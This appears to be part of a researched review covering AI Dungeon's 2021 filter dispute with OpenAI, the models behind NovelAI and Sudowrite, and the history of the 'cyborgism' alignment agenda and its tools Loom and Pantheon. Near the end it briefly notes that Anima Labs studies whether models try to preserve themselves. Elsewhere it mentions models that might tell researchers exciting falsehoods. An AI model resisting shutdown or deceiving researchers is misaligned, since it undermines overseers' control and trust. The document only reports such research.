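In early 2021, some players were using AI Dungeon to create stories depicting the sexual exploitation of children. Latitude writes in *OpenAI and Filters* that it became aware of this and started discussions with OpenAI, then its only supplier of language models. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) instead reports that OpenAI discovered the problem through its monitoring and demanded immediate action.

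OpenAI changed its policy to ban such material, and Latitude agreed with the ban. But Latitude had to either build its own filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which also blocked sex and fantasy violence. It built its own and began testing it on 26 April without telling players.

The filter made obvious mistakes. It flagged an "eight-year-old laptop", according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*. In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, one player said it had flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle and blocked a scene in another story in which a mother hugged her children goodbye. Latitude's staff could read private stories that the filter flagged, and if a flag seemed correct, they could look through the player's other stories too. The game's rating on Google Play fell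 from a high of 4.8 to 2.6.

A filter is particularly hard to apply fairly to this kind of writing because each passage the model generates becomes part of the next prompt, so a player can break the rules with words they didn't write. Players found unsafe material in the text that Latitude had used to tune the model. Latitude removed it and trained a new model, then learned that the data for OpenAI's base model also contained unsafe material. The game therefore kept generating banned content, and some players lost their accounts because of it.

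In May 2021, about 100 excerpts from the players' stories appeared on the message board 4chan. Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to the company Taskup. Latitude had never used Taskup for moderation, so it asked whether OpenAI knew of the company.

In August, Latitude stopped reading private stories and reached a compromise with OpenAI. When a request triggered OpenAI's filter, the game would send it to one of Latitude's own slower models instead of blocking the player. Latitude later changed its main supplier and stopped relying on any single one.

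An alignment researcher could have the same problem with a hosted model. Simulating a deceptive AI that plans a cyberattack may trigger a filter meant for real attackers, even when the model wrote the text that triggered it.

### NovelAI

NovelAI grew out of this dispute. Utah Business reported that its Discord server went from no members to more than 6,000 within days of Latitude's announcement, before the product had a test version. NovelAI planned to use GPT-Neo, an open-weight model that OpenAI did not control.

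The user writes in a story editor and the model continues the text, or the user can switch to a text-adventure mode. As in AI Dungeon, the user can retry a continuation. NovelAI's *Models* gives the history of the models behind the editor:

| Model | Released | Parameters | How NovelAI made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigurd | June 2021 | 6 billion | Tuned GPT-J, an open base model |
| Euterpe | January 2022 | 13 billion | Tuned an open model from the Fairseq family |
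| Krake | March 2022 | 20 billion | Tuned GPT-NeoX, an open base model |
| Clio | May 2023 | 3 billion | Trained from scratch |
| Kayra | July 2023 | 13 billion | Trained from scratch |
| Erato | September 2024 | 70 billion | Trained Llama 3 70B Base further |
| GLM-4.6 | October 2025 | 355 billion | Used a chat model unchanged |
| Xialong | March 2026 | 355 billion | Tuned GLM-4.6 on stories |

Because NovelAI uses its own models, it doesn't have to pass a supplier's content rules on to its customers, and it can specialise in fiction. Its early models were open base models tuned on stories. For Clio and Kayra, the company also controlled the pretraining text, about 1.6 trillion tokens for each. It then moved to a stronger starting point, Meta's Llama 3 base model, and used more compute to train it further than it had used for all of Kayra's training.

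NovelAI has also published the weights of several retired models, including Krake and Clio, so people who preferred Krake's prose can still run it. OpenAI's davinci is no longer available to the people who preferred it.

NovelAI's move to GLM-4.6, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI, brought a much larger model and about four times as much context. It also meant using a chat model to continue prose. According to *Changes from Previous Models to GLM*, tapwavezodiac's unofficial guide to the preceding version, NovelAI divides the story into user and assistant messages behind the scenes. If the story has no messages yet, the program adds one from the user that reads "Write a story, or perhaps a poem." When the context is long enough, it also adds a message that reads "Continue." Writers can replace the default instruction by starting the story with their own.

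NovelAI warned that the untuned model might sometimes behave in undesirable ways, and released Xialong about six months later. It promises that Xialong, unlike models trained with reinforcement learning, will give "genuinely different outcomes on retries". If this is true, training on stories can restore some of the variety that post-training hides, as Fortier and colleagues' experiments suggest it might. But NovelAI gives no measurements to support the promise. A test would need to compare many retries from GLM-4.6 and Xialong on the same openings.

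### Sudowrite

Sudowrite is aimed at authors, some of whom use it to write novels for publication. In an early interview on The Creative Penn, a podcast for writers, co-founder Amit Gupta explained how it could suggest sensory details, character descriptions and plot twists. It has since gained many more tools. AI Apps for Authors' *Sudowrite* describes one called Expand that continues the writer's text, another for brainstorming, and a visual workspace called Canvas. Canvas looks a little like Loom's map, but it is for planning a story with outline templates rather than keeping alternative continuations.

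In March 2025 Sudowrite released its own fiction model, Muse, which is unrelated to the AI Dungeon model of the same name. The company complained that other models are "trained to give answers", and promised that Muse would avoid moralising, forced happy endings and overused words such as "tapestries". Sudowrite's documentation says the company measured AI clichés during training and removed them. AI Apps for Authors reports that the company trained Muse on published novels and short stories, but Sudowrite didn't say in its announcement which model it started from.

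Removing clichés from a model's writing doesn't necessarily make it more varied, since the model could avoid every overused word and still give each detective a dead wife. Sudowrite's announcement relies on praise from early users and gives no figures for how much Muse's outputs vary.

Sudowrite calls Muse a "model system", in which several AI agents extract information from the writer's notes, plan, write and revise. A writer can use it for a short passage, but the Draft tool turns an outline of scenes into a first draft of a chapter. Using Draft is closer to delegating the work than to steering it, and the writer makes far fewer decisions per word than someone who chooses each paragraph.

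### How many people use and pay for them

Companies publish little about demand for these tools. NovelAI and Sudowrite appear to publish no figures for active users or revenue. Latitude credits AI Dungeon with "millions of players" since 2019 in its April 2026 announcement of a new product, *Voyage Launches the First AI-Native RPG Platform, Signaling the Future of Gaming*, but doesn't give the number of current players or what they spend.

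AppGoblin's *AI Dungeon* estimates use of the game's phone apps, and a short company profile titled *Sudowrite* gives that company's funding. For comparison, *Character.AI*, by the investor research firm Sacra, covers a popular service for chatting with fictional characters. Sacra also covers Wrtn, a South Korean company that sells character chat and interactive stories.

| Product | Estimate or reported figure | Date | Source |
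|---|---|---|---|
| AI Dungeon | Over 1 million players about six weeks after launch | Early 2020 | Utah Business |
| AI Dungeon on iOS | 40,100 monthly users and under $10,000 in monthly revenue | May 2026 | AppGoblin |
| AI Dungeon on Android | 3.5 million installs in total | Early 2026 | AppGoblin |
| Sudowrite | About $3 million raised from angel investors | April 2026 | *Sudowrite* |
| Character.AI | $30 million in annualised revenue | July 2025 | Sacra |
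| Wrtn's two story and chat apps | Over $8 million in monthly revenue from fewer than 500,000 monthly users | April 2026 | Sacra |

The iOS revenue estimate is equivalent to fewer than 670 subscriptions at AI Dungeon's lowest paid price. It almost certainly understates the game's income, because people can also subscribe on the web, and Latitude's *About Shadow Tiers* says its plans for the heaviest users are available only there. Ordinary plans cost from $14.99 to $99.99 a month, according to Latitude's *Memberships & Benefits*. Much of the difference between them is in how much of the story the model can read. With DeepSeek V3.2, the cheapest plan includes 4,000 tokens of context and the $99.99 plan includes 32,000. Latitude has kept adding expensive plans, so presumably some people buy them.

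Character chat seems to be a much larger business. Character.AI has reported 20 million monthly users, and Wrtn's apps earn more than $16 a month per user. General chat assistants are larger still, and their popularity was one of OpenAI's reasons for closing its base models.

Since 2023, the continuation products have moved towards chat, though more in their models than in their interfaces. AI Dungeon and NovelAI now rely heavily on models that follow instructions, and NovelAI sends a player's moves in text adventures to the model Xialong as instructions. Users of both products still work in a continuous story that they can edit. Latitude's newest product, Voyage, instead adds a rule-based engine that tracks health, belongings and relationships so that the language model can't lose or make up these details.

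### What customers want from the method

These products show that many people enjoy steering a model through a text, and that some will pay for it every month. They are weaker evidence for the cyborgists' preference for base models, since customers have stayed through several changes of model. Customers object most clearly to moralising, repetition and clichés, all of which a company can reduce by training a chat model on fiction.

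The demand is also weak evidence of whether the method helps research. A player can tell at once whether a scene is fun, and errors in a fictional history do no harm. Much of the appeal is specific to private fiction. According to Vice, a security researcher who accessed AI Dungeon's data in 2021 estimated that about a third of its stories were sexually explicit.

Latitude picks the models for its Dynamic options partly by player engagement and retention, which could favour a model that tells researchers exciting falsehoods. It has also advertised one of its models as needing fewer retries and edits. This suits players who want to get on with the story, but a researcher may want more retries if each gives a different continuation.

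Demand for the research version of the method has been much smaller. Few people have downloaded the Obsidian loom plugin, although it is free.

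## What the agenda produced from 2023 to 2026

The agenda and the work behind it produced practical advice, an experimental interface and an influential way of describing language models. The agenda's effect on the speed of alignment research is much harder to establish. Kees and janus recognised from the start that cyborgism might not speed up that research enough to matter. *Cyborgism* describes one way this could happen, in which developers lose touch with their users, get feedback too slowly and spend their time on useless software.

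### Janus's experience with GPT-3

In the post's appendix, janus wrote that GPT-3 had not been "massively directly helpful" for alignment research, because it was too weak and contributing directly to the field is hard. Janus had used it to look for new concepts, imagine futures shaped by AI and turn outlines into drafts of forum posts. It was good at inventing elaborate proposals in the style of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and at naming the ideas in them, but it wasn't strong enough to help much with formalising ideas.

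Janus also reports a running joke in which a collaborator would suggest an idea and janus would reply that GPT had suggested it days, weeks or months earlier. Janus says this was basically true, but it is weak evidence that the model helped. A tree of 10,000 pages, like janus's largest, will contain rough versions of many later ideas, along with far more that nobody followed up. The collaborator also seems to have reached the ideas they suggested without the tree.

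Janus's intensive use of GPT-3 also lasted only about six months. Janus then turned to other things, such as communicating with people, and later called the change largely a mistake.

Janus valued the indirect benefits most. Janus had learned from long sessions with GPT-3 how such models behave, which made strange behavior easier to notice. Janus also expected the practice at steering to carry over to stronger models. The best-known results of this experience are the simulator concept and the early observation of mode collapse.

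### Where the two best-known ideas came from

Janus says the concepts in "Simulators" came from exploring GPT-3 at length, although the model gave little direct help with writing the post. The post also includes some framings that janus had developed with GPT-3. This is the clearest case of a published alignment idea that work in a loom helped shape, though the idea is a way of describing models, not a method for making them safe.

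The idea spread well beyond its first audience. Shanahan and colleagues helped to spread it by presenting it in an academic paper, but they didn't discover it independently, since two of them, McDonell and Reynolds, had also written the 2021 paper on Loom's ideas. The *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, a November 2023 survey of the field, lists "role play" among cyborgism's own outputs, presumably meaning the Shanahan paper. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic credit janus as one of several predecessors, which is better evidence of the idea's influence.

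Other people had already worked out how to use the idea in practice. In 2020 Gwern was advising users to imagine that a person had written the text they wanted, and by 2021 developers could get a base model to play an assistant by showing it sample conversations. Janus added an explicit distinction between the model and its characters, and described what this might mean for AI safety. Experience with base models probably helped, because a chat model usually presents a single character, which makes the distinction easy to miss. Gwern's example suggests that a person could learn a lot from a base model without using a tree of branches.

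The discovery of mode collapse depended more directly on base models. Janus compared text-davinci-002, a tuned model, with the base model davinci and saw how little the tuned model's answers varied. Someone who had used only the tuned model would have had no baseline. Loom makes the contrast easy to see by showing completions side by side, but anyone with API access could have found it by sending the same prompt ten times. The later experiments on variety used automated sampling and didn't need a loom.

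It is reasonable to credit cyborgists with noticing the problem early, but others might well have noticed it without them. Companies and academics had their own reasons to compare tuned models with base ones, and users complained about repetitive answers without knowing any theory.

### Training programmes in 2023

Two programmes for people new to AI safety took up cyborgism in 2023: AI Safety Camp, where small teams work on a project, and SERI MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. The camp's team considered the theory mostly speculation and wanted to give it a firmer basis by using the models, recording what happened, and building tools and datasets. It also hoped to produce a library of prompts for fields such as philosophy and alignment, so that experts wouldn't have to spend hours finding one that worked.

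In May 2023 Kees and two others published a guide, "The Compleat Cybornaut". It advises starting a tree with five to ten completions at a time, then dropping to one or two a few levels down. If a promising thread gets stuck, the user can raise the temperature or ask for more completions. The camp's team also explored with the base model code-davinci-002 and refined the results with ChatGPT running GPT-4. The guide presents this division of work tentatively, since GPT-4 was also the newer and more capable model.

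When users paid for every token, steering closely through many short completions cost more than requesting one long completion, because the model processes the whole prompt again for each request. Suppose a user starts with a 2,000-token prompt and adds 400 tokens. A single request processes 2,000 prompt tokens, while ten requests for 40 tokens each process about 21,800, not counting any completions the user rejects.

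The guide also distinguishes between "variance friendly" and "variance hostile" subjects. An odd turn in a story can seem intended, but a false claim in a scientific paper is likely to lead to more. The guide describes technical alignment research as probably variance hostile, because there are unlikely to be many ways to design an aligned AI. It treats producing new theories and experiments as beyond the models of the time, and sees more promise in using them to review literature, survey research methods and write up results.

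Summarising papers and drafting reports were much less ambitious goals than the hope, three months earlier, that cyborgs would have thoughts nobody could have had alone. Chat models are also usually more convenient than base models for these jobs.

The team tried the method on several subjects, including moral philosophy, and a two-part post called "Philosophical Cyborg" followed in June. Philosophy suits the method better than engineering does, since an unusual answer may be worth thinking about even if it is wrong. That also makes it hard to tell from philosophy whether the method improves anyone's work. The guide gives advice and impressions but does not compare what people achieved with and without a loom.

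### Pantheon

Kees and Sofia Vanhanen released the agenda's next tool, Pantheon, in July 2024. In *Pantheon Interface*, they present it as the opposite of ordinary prompting, because the AI prompts the person. The user types one thought after another, as in a diary, while AI characters called "daemons" add comments and questions. The user is supposed to keep writing without waiting for them.

When a researcher types a thought, such as "I think this test measures obedience, and we want to measure honesty," the program picks a daemon at random and sends it that thought and the earlier ones on the same branch, but none of the daemons' previous comments. A chat model, GPT-4o by default, then lists many possible replies. Further prompts tell it to narrow the list, favouring surprising replies, until one remains, and the researcher sees only that one. The researcher can click on the comment to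 see the rest of the process. The researcher can also branch from an earlier thought, so the tree contains the person's writing, whereas Loom's mostly contains the model's.

Base models had a much smaller part in the project than Kees and Vanhanen had planned. They wrote prompts that gave base-model characters interesting personalities, and some worked fairly well until a user's text was added. That text looked nothing like the text in the prompt, and the characters "would always collapse into chaotic nonsense". It was also hard to invent a document in which a character would have any reason to reply to someone's private notes. In the released version, the base model only predicts what the user will write next.

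This failure matters because the agenda's long-term aim was to join a model to a person's thinking. Loom users avoid the problem by adapting to the model and interfering with its text as little as possible. Kees and Vanhanen call Loom "LLM-centered" for this reason, and wanted Pantheon to require less of the user. They achieved this mainly by switching to a chat model. To bring base models back, they suggested that a program could build a prompt that fits the user's words into a story, or that a base model could supply unusual ideas for a chat model to develop. They had tried the second approach a little.

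Mode collapse returned with the chat model that the developers used in place of the base model. One user read the daemons' intermediate steps and found that many questions in the first list were better than the ones the daemons finally asked. One of the developers had noticed this too, and explained that they selected for surprise because the daemons otherwise kept giving the same stock responses. The developers also tried a program to choose the most suitable daemon for each thought, but it kept picking the same few.

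Pantheon's developers had no particular target use in mind. They used it for brainstorming, personal problems, journals and work logs, and found that it helped them start writing. They estimated that it cost very roughly a dollar an hour. They judged the possible harms to be minimal and published the code, although Kees and janus had proposed in 2023 to keep the more effective tools private.

At the launch, the developers said they mostly expected to move on to other projects. Vanhanen later co-founded Mosaic Labs and became its chief technology officer, and still works on new interfaces for language models.

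### Staff, money and outputs

Outsiders can follow the agenda through three yearly surveys of AI safety research. The first two, from 2023 and 2024, give cyborgism its own entry and list janus and Kees as its main people. The third is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025).

| Survey | Place of cyborgism | Full-time staff | Outputs listed | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
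| 2023 | Own entry | About 6, marked as uncertain | The agenda post and "role play" | Unknown |
| 2024 | Own entry | Unknown | Pantheon | Unknown |
| 2025 | Cross-reference under "character training" | None given | None given | None given |

The 2023 survey put the number of people working on cyborgism at six, which was respectable for an alignment agenda when several others had one or two. Cyborgism was still far smaller than the effort it opposed, OpenAI's Superalignment team, which aimed to build an automated alignment researcher. The survey estimated that the team had 30 staff and about $100 million worth of computing power. It didn't last either, and by 2025 Arb Research could find no named successor at OpenAI.

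The only critique of cyborgism listed in either early survey comes from the agenda itself. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) otherwise repeats the previous year's summary almost word for word, which suggests that the agenda had changed little.

Cyborgism's reduction to a cross-reference in the 2025 survey is harder to interpret. Arb Research had reorganised the survey less around charismatic people and more around types of solution, and did not put cyborgism in its "graveyard" of inactive projects. The surveys are also shallow, as Arb Research acknowledges in their titles. For 2025, the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and concentrated on papers and blog posts, leaving out most of what people write in chat servers and private documents.

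Much cyborgist discussion takes place in those settings. Kees and janus invited readers to a Discord server in 2023, and one participant in a 2026 forum discussion said that keeping up with the field mostly means talking to people in person. The surveys may therefore have missed good work. But work that reaches only people who know the right group can't do much to speed up alignment research, and outsiders can't check it.

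### From using models to studying them

Arb Research's survey lists janus under two headings, character training and "model psychopathology", neither of which concerns tools for researchers. Character training is the study of how developers shape a model's persona. Model psychopathology collects strange behaviours in language models as evidence for theories of how they work, and includes *Artificial Hivemind*, the study of repetitive answers.

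In 2025, Janus and Antra Tessera founded Anima Labs, a non-profit for this kind of research. Its topics include whether models try to preserve themselves, how they behave in groups, and what long interactive tests find that fixed ones miss. It also campaigns for access to retired models and plans to use interpretability and further training.

The interviewer in *A conversation with Anima Labs* (2026) places the organisation close to a looser community known as "the borgs", and says these researchers are distinctive in taking models' apparent inner lives seriously and interpreting what the models write quite directly. This continues janus's old habit of spending long hours with a model and watching for anything odd. But understanding the model is the purpose at Anima Labs, whereas in 2023 it was a side benefit of using the model to think about alignment.

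Anima Labs' planned experiments could help check such interpretations, because a claim about a model's motives is more convincing if changing the model's internals changes its behaviour as the claim predicts.

How far ahead this community is is a matter of opinion. In the 2026 forum discussion of Marks and colleagues' essay, one reader called the essay a nice summary of cyborgist views from about two years earlier, and thought this showed that a leading company was at least a year behind in understanding its own models. Another participant doubted that the subject still counted as cyborgism, except in the social sense that many of the same people were involved. Others asked for reading to bring them up to date.

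Antra Tessera, arguing for easier access to Claude 3 Opus, claims that community exploration of models has already led to successful alignment research. That may well be right, but the claim is about close study of models in general. Claude 3 Opus is a chat model, so successes with it would support janus's patient, curious approach more than the case for base models or looms.

### Successors and defectors

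The aim of keeping a person in charge has lasted longer than the preference for base models. LessWrong's topic page for *Cyborgism* lists later projects such as "Live Machinery", subtitled as an interface design philosophy, and "Live Conversational Threads", subtitled as not an AI notetaker. In February 2026, the post "AI for Human Reasoning for Rationalists" linked to the original agenda. These titles emphasise human reasoning and interface design, and none mentions a particular kind of model.

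The topic page is still a stub, with only about 15 posts. One of them is about whole brain emulation, which has little to do with prompting a language model.

Some of the people involved early on turned to automating alignment research instead. Jacques Thibodeau commented on drafts of the 2023 post and discussed cyborgism on a podcast that March. In 2025 he co-wrote "Automating AI Safety: What we can do today", and Arb Research lists his organisation, Coordinal Research, among those active that year without public results. As research agents improved, automation had become a more obvious way than cyborgism to use models for alignment work.

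### The missing measurement

The 2023 survey summarizes cyborgism's promise as "More alignment research per year and dollar". Researchers could measure this at least roughly, but none of the outputs in the surveys does so. Neither the camp's guide nor the launch post for Pantheon includes a controlled comparison.

If the method gave each user only a modest benefit, it would have needed many users to make up for the work put into it. Suppose six people spend a year building tools and training others, and everyone who adopts the method becomes 5% faster. Each user then gains about one-twentieth of a year's work annually, so 120 users would need a year to make up for the six years of labour, and 12 users would need a decade. A single important idea could justify the work much sooner, as the agenda's founders hoped, but someone would then have to show that the idea came from the method.

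Cyborgism's defenders can reply that its users lost their best models before they had tried the approach properly. OpenAI announced the closure of code-davinci-002 about six weeks after the agenda appeared. The camp's team was still using the model in mid-April, but a model facing closure was a poor basis for a research programme. Only selected researchers could use GPT-4's base model, which janus rated well above GPT-3 for alignment research. Disappointing results with GPT-3 are therefore weak evidence of what a hundred trained users could have done with GPT-4's base model.

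The argument is strongest for 2023 and the first half of 2024. In July 2024 Meta released the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, and larger open-weight base models followed. The guide had predicted that open models would keep the practice alive even if companies stopped offering their best base models, but by then the agenda had few people left to use them and no known funder to pay for the hardware. Better access might not have saved Pantheon's original design either, since janus had found GPT-4's base model even less forgiving of incoherent prompts than earlier ones.
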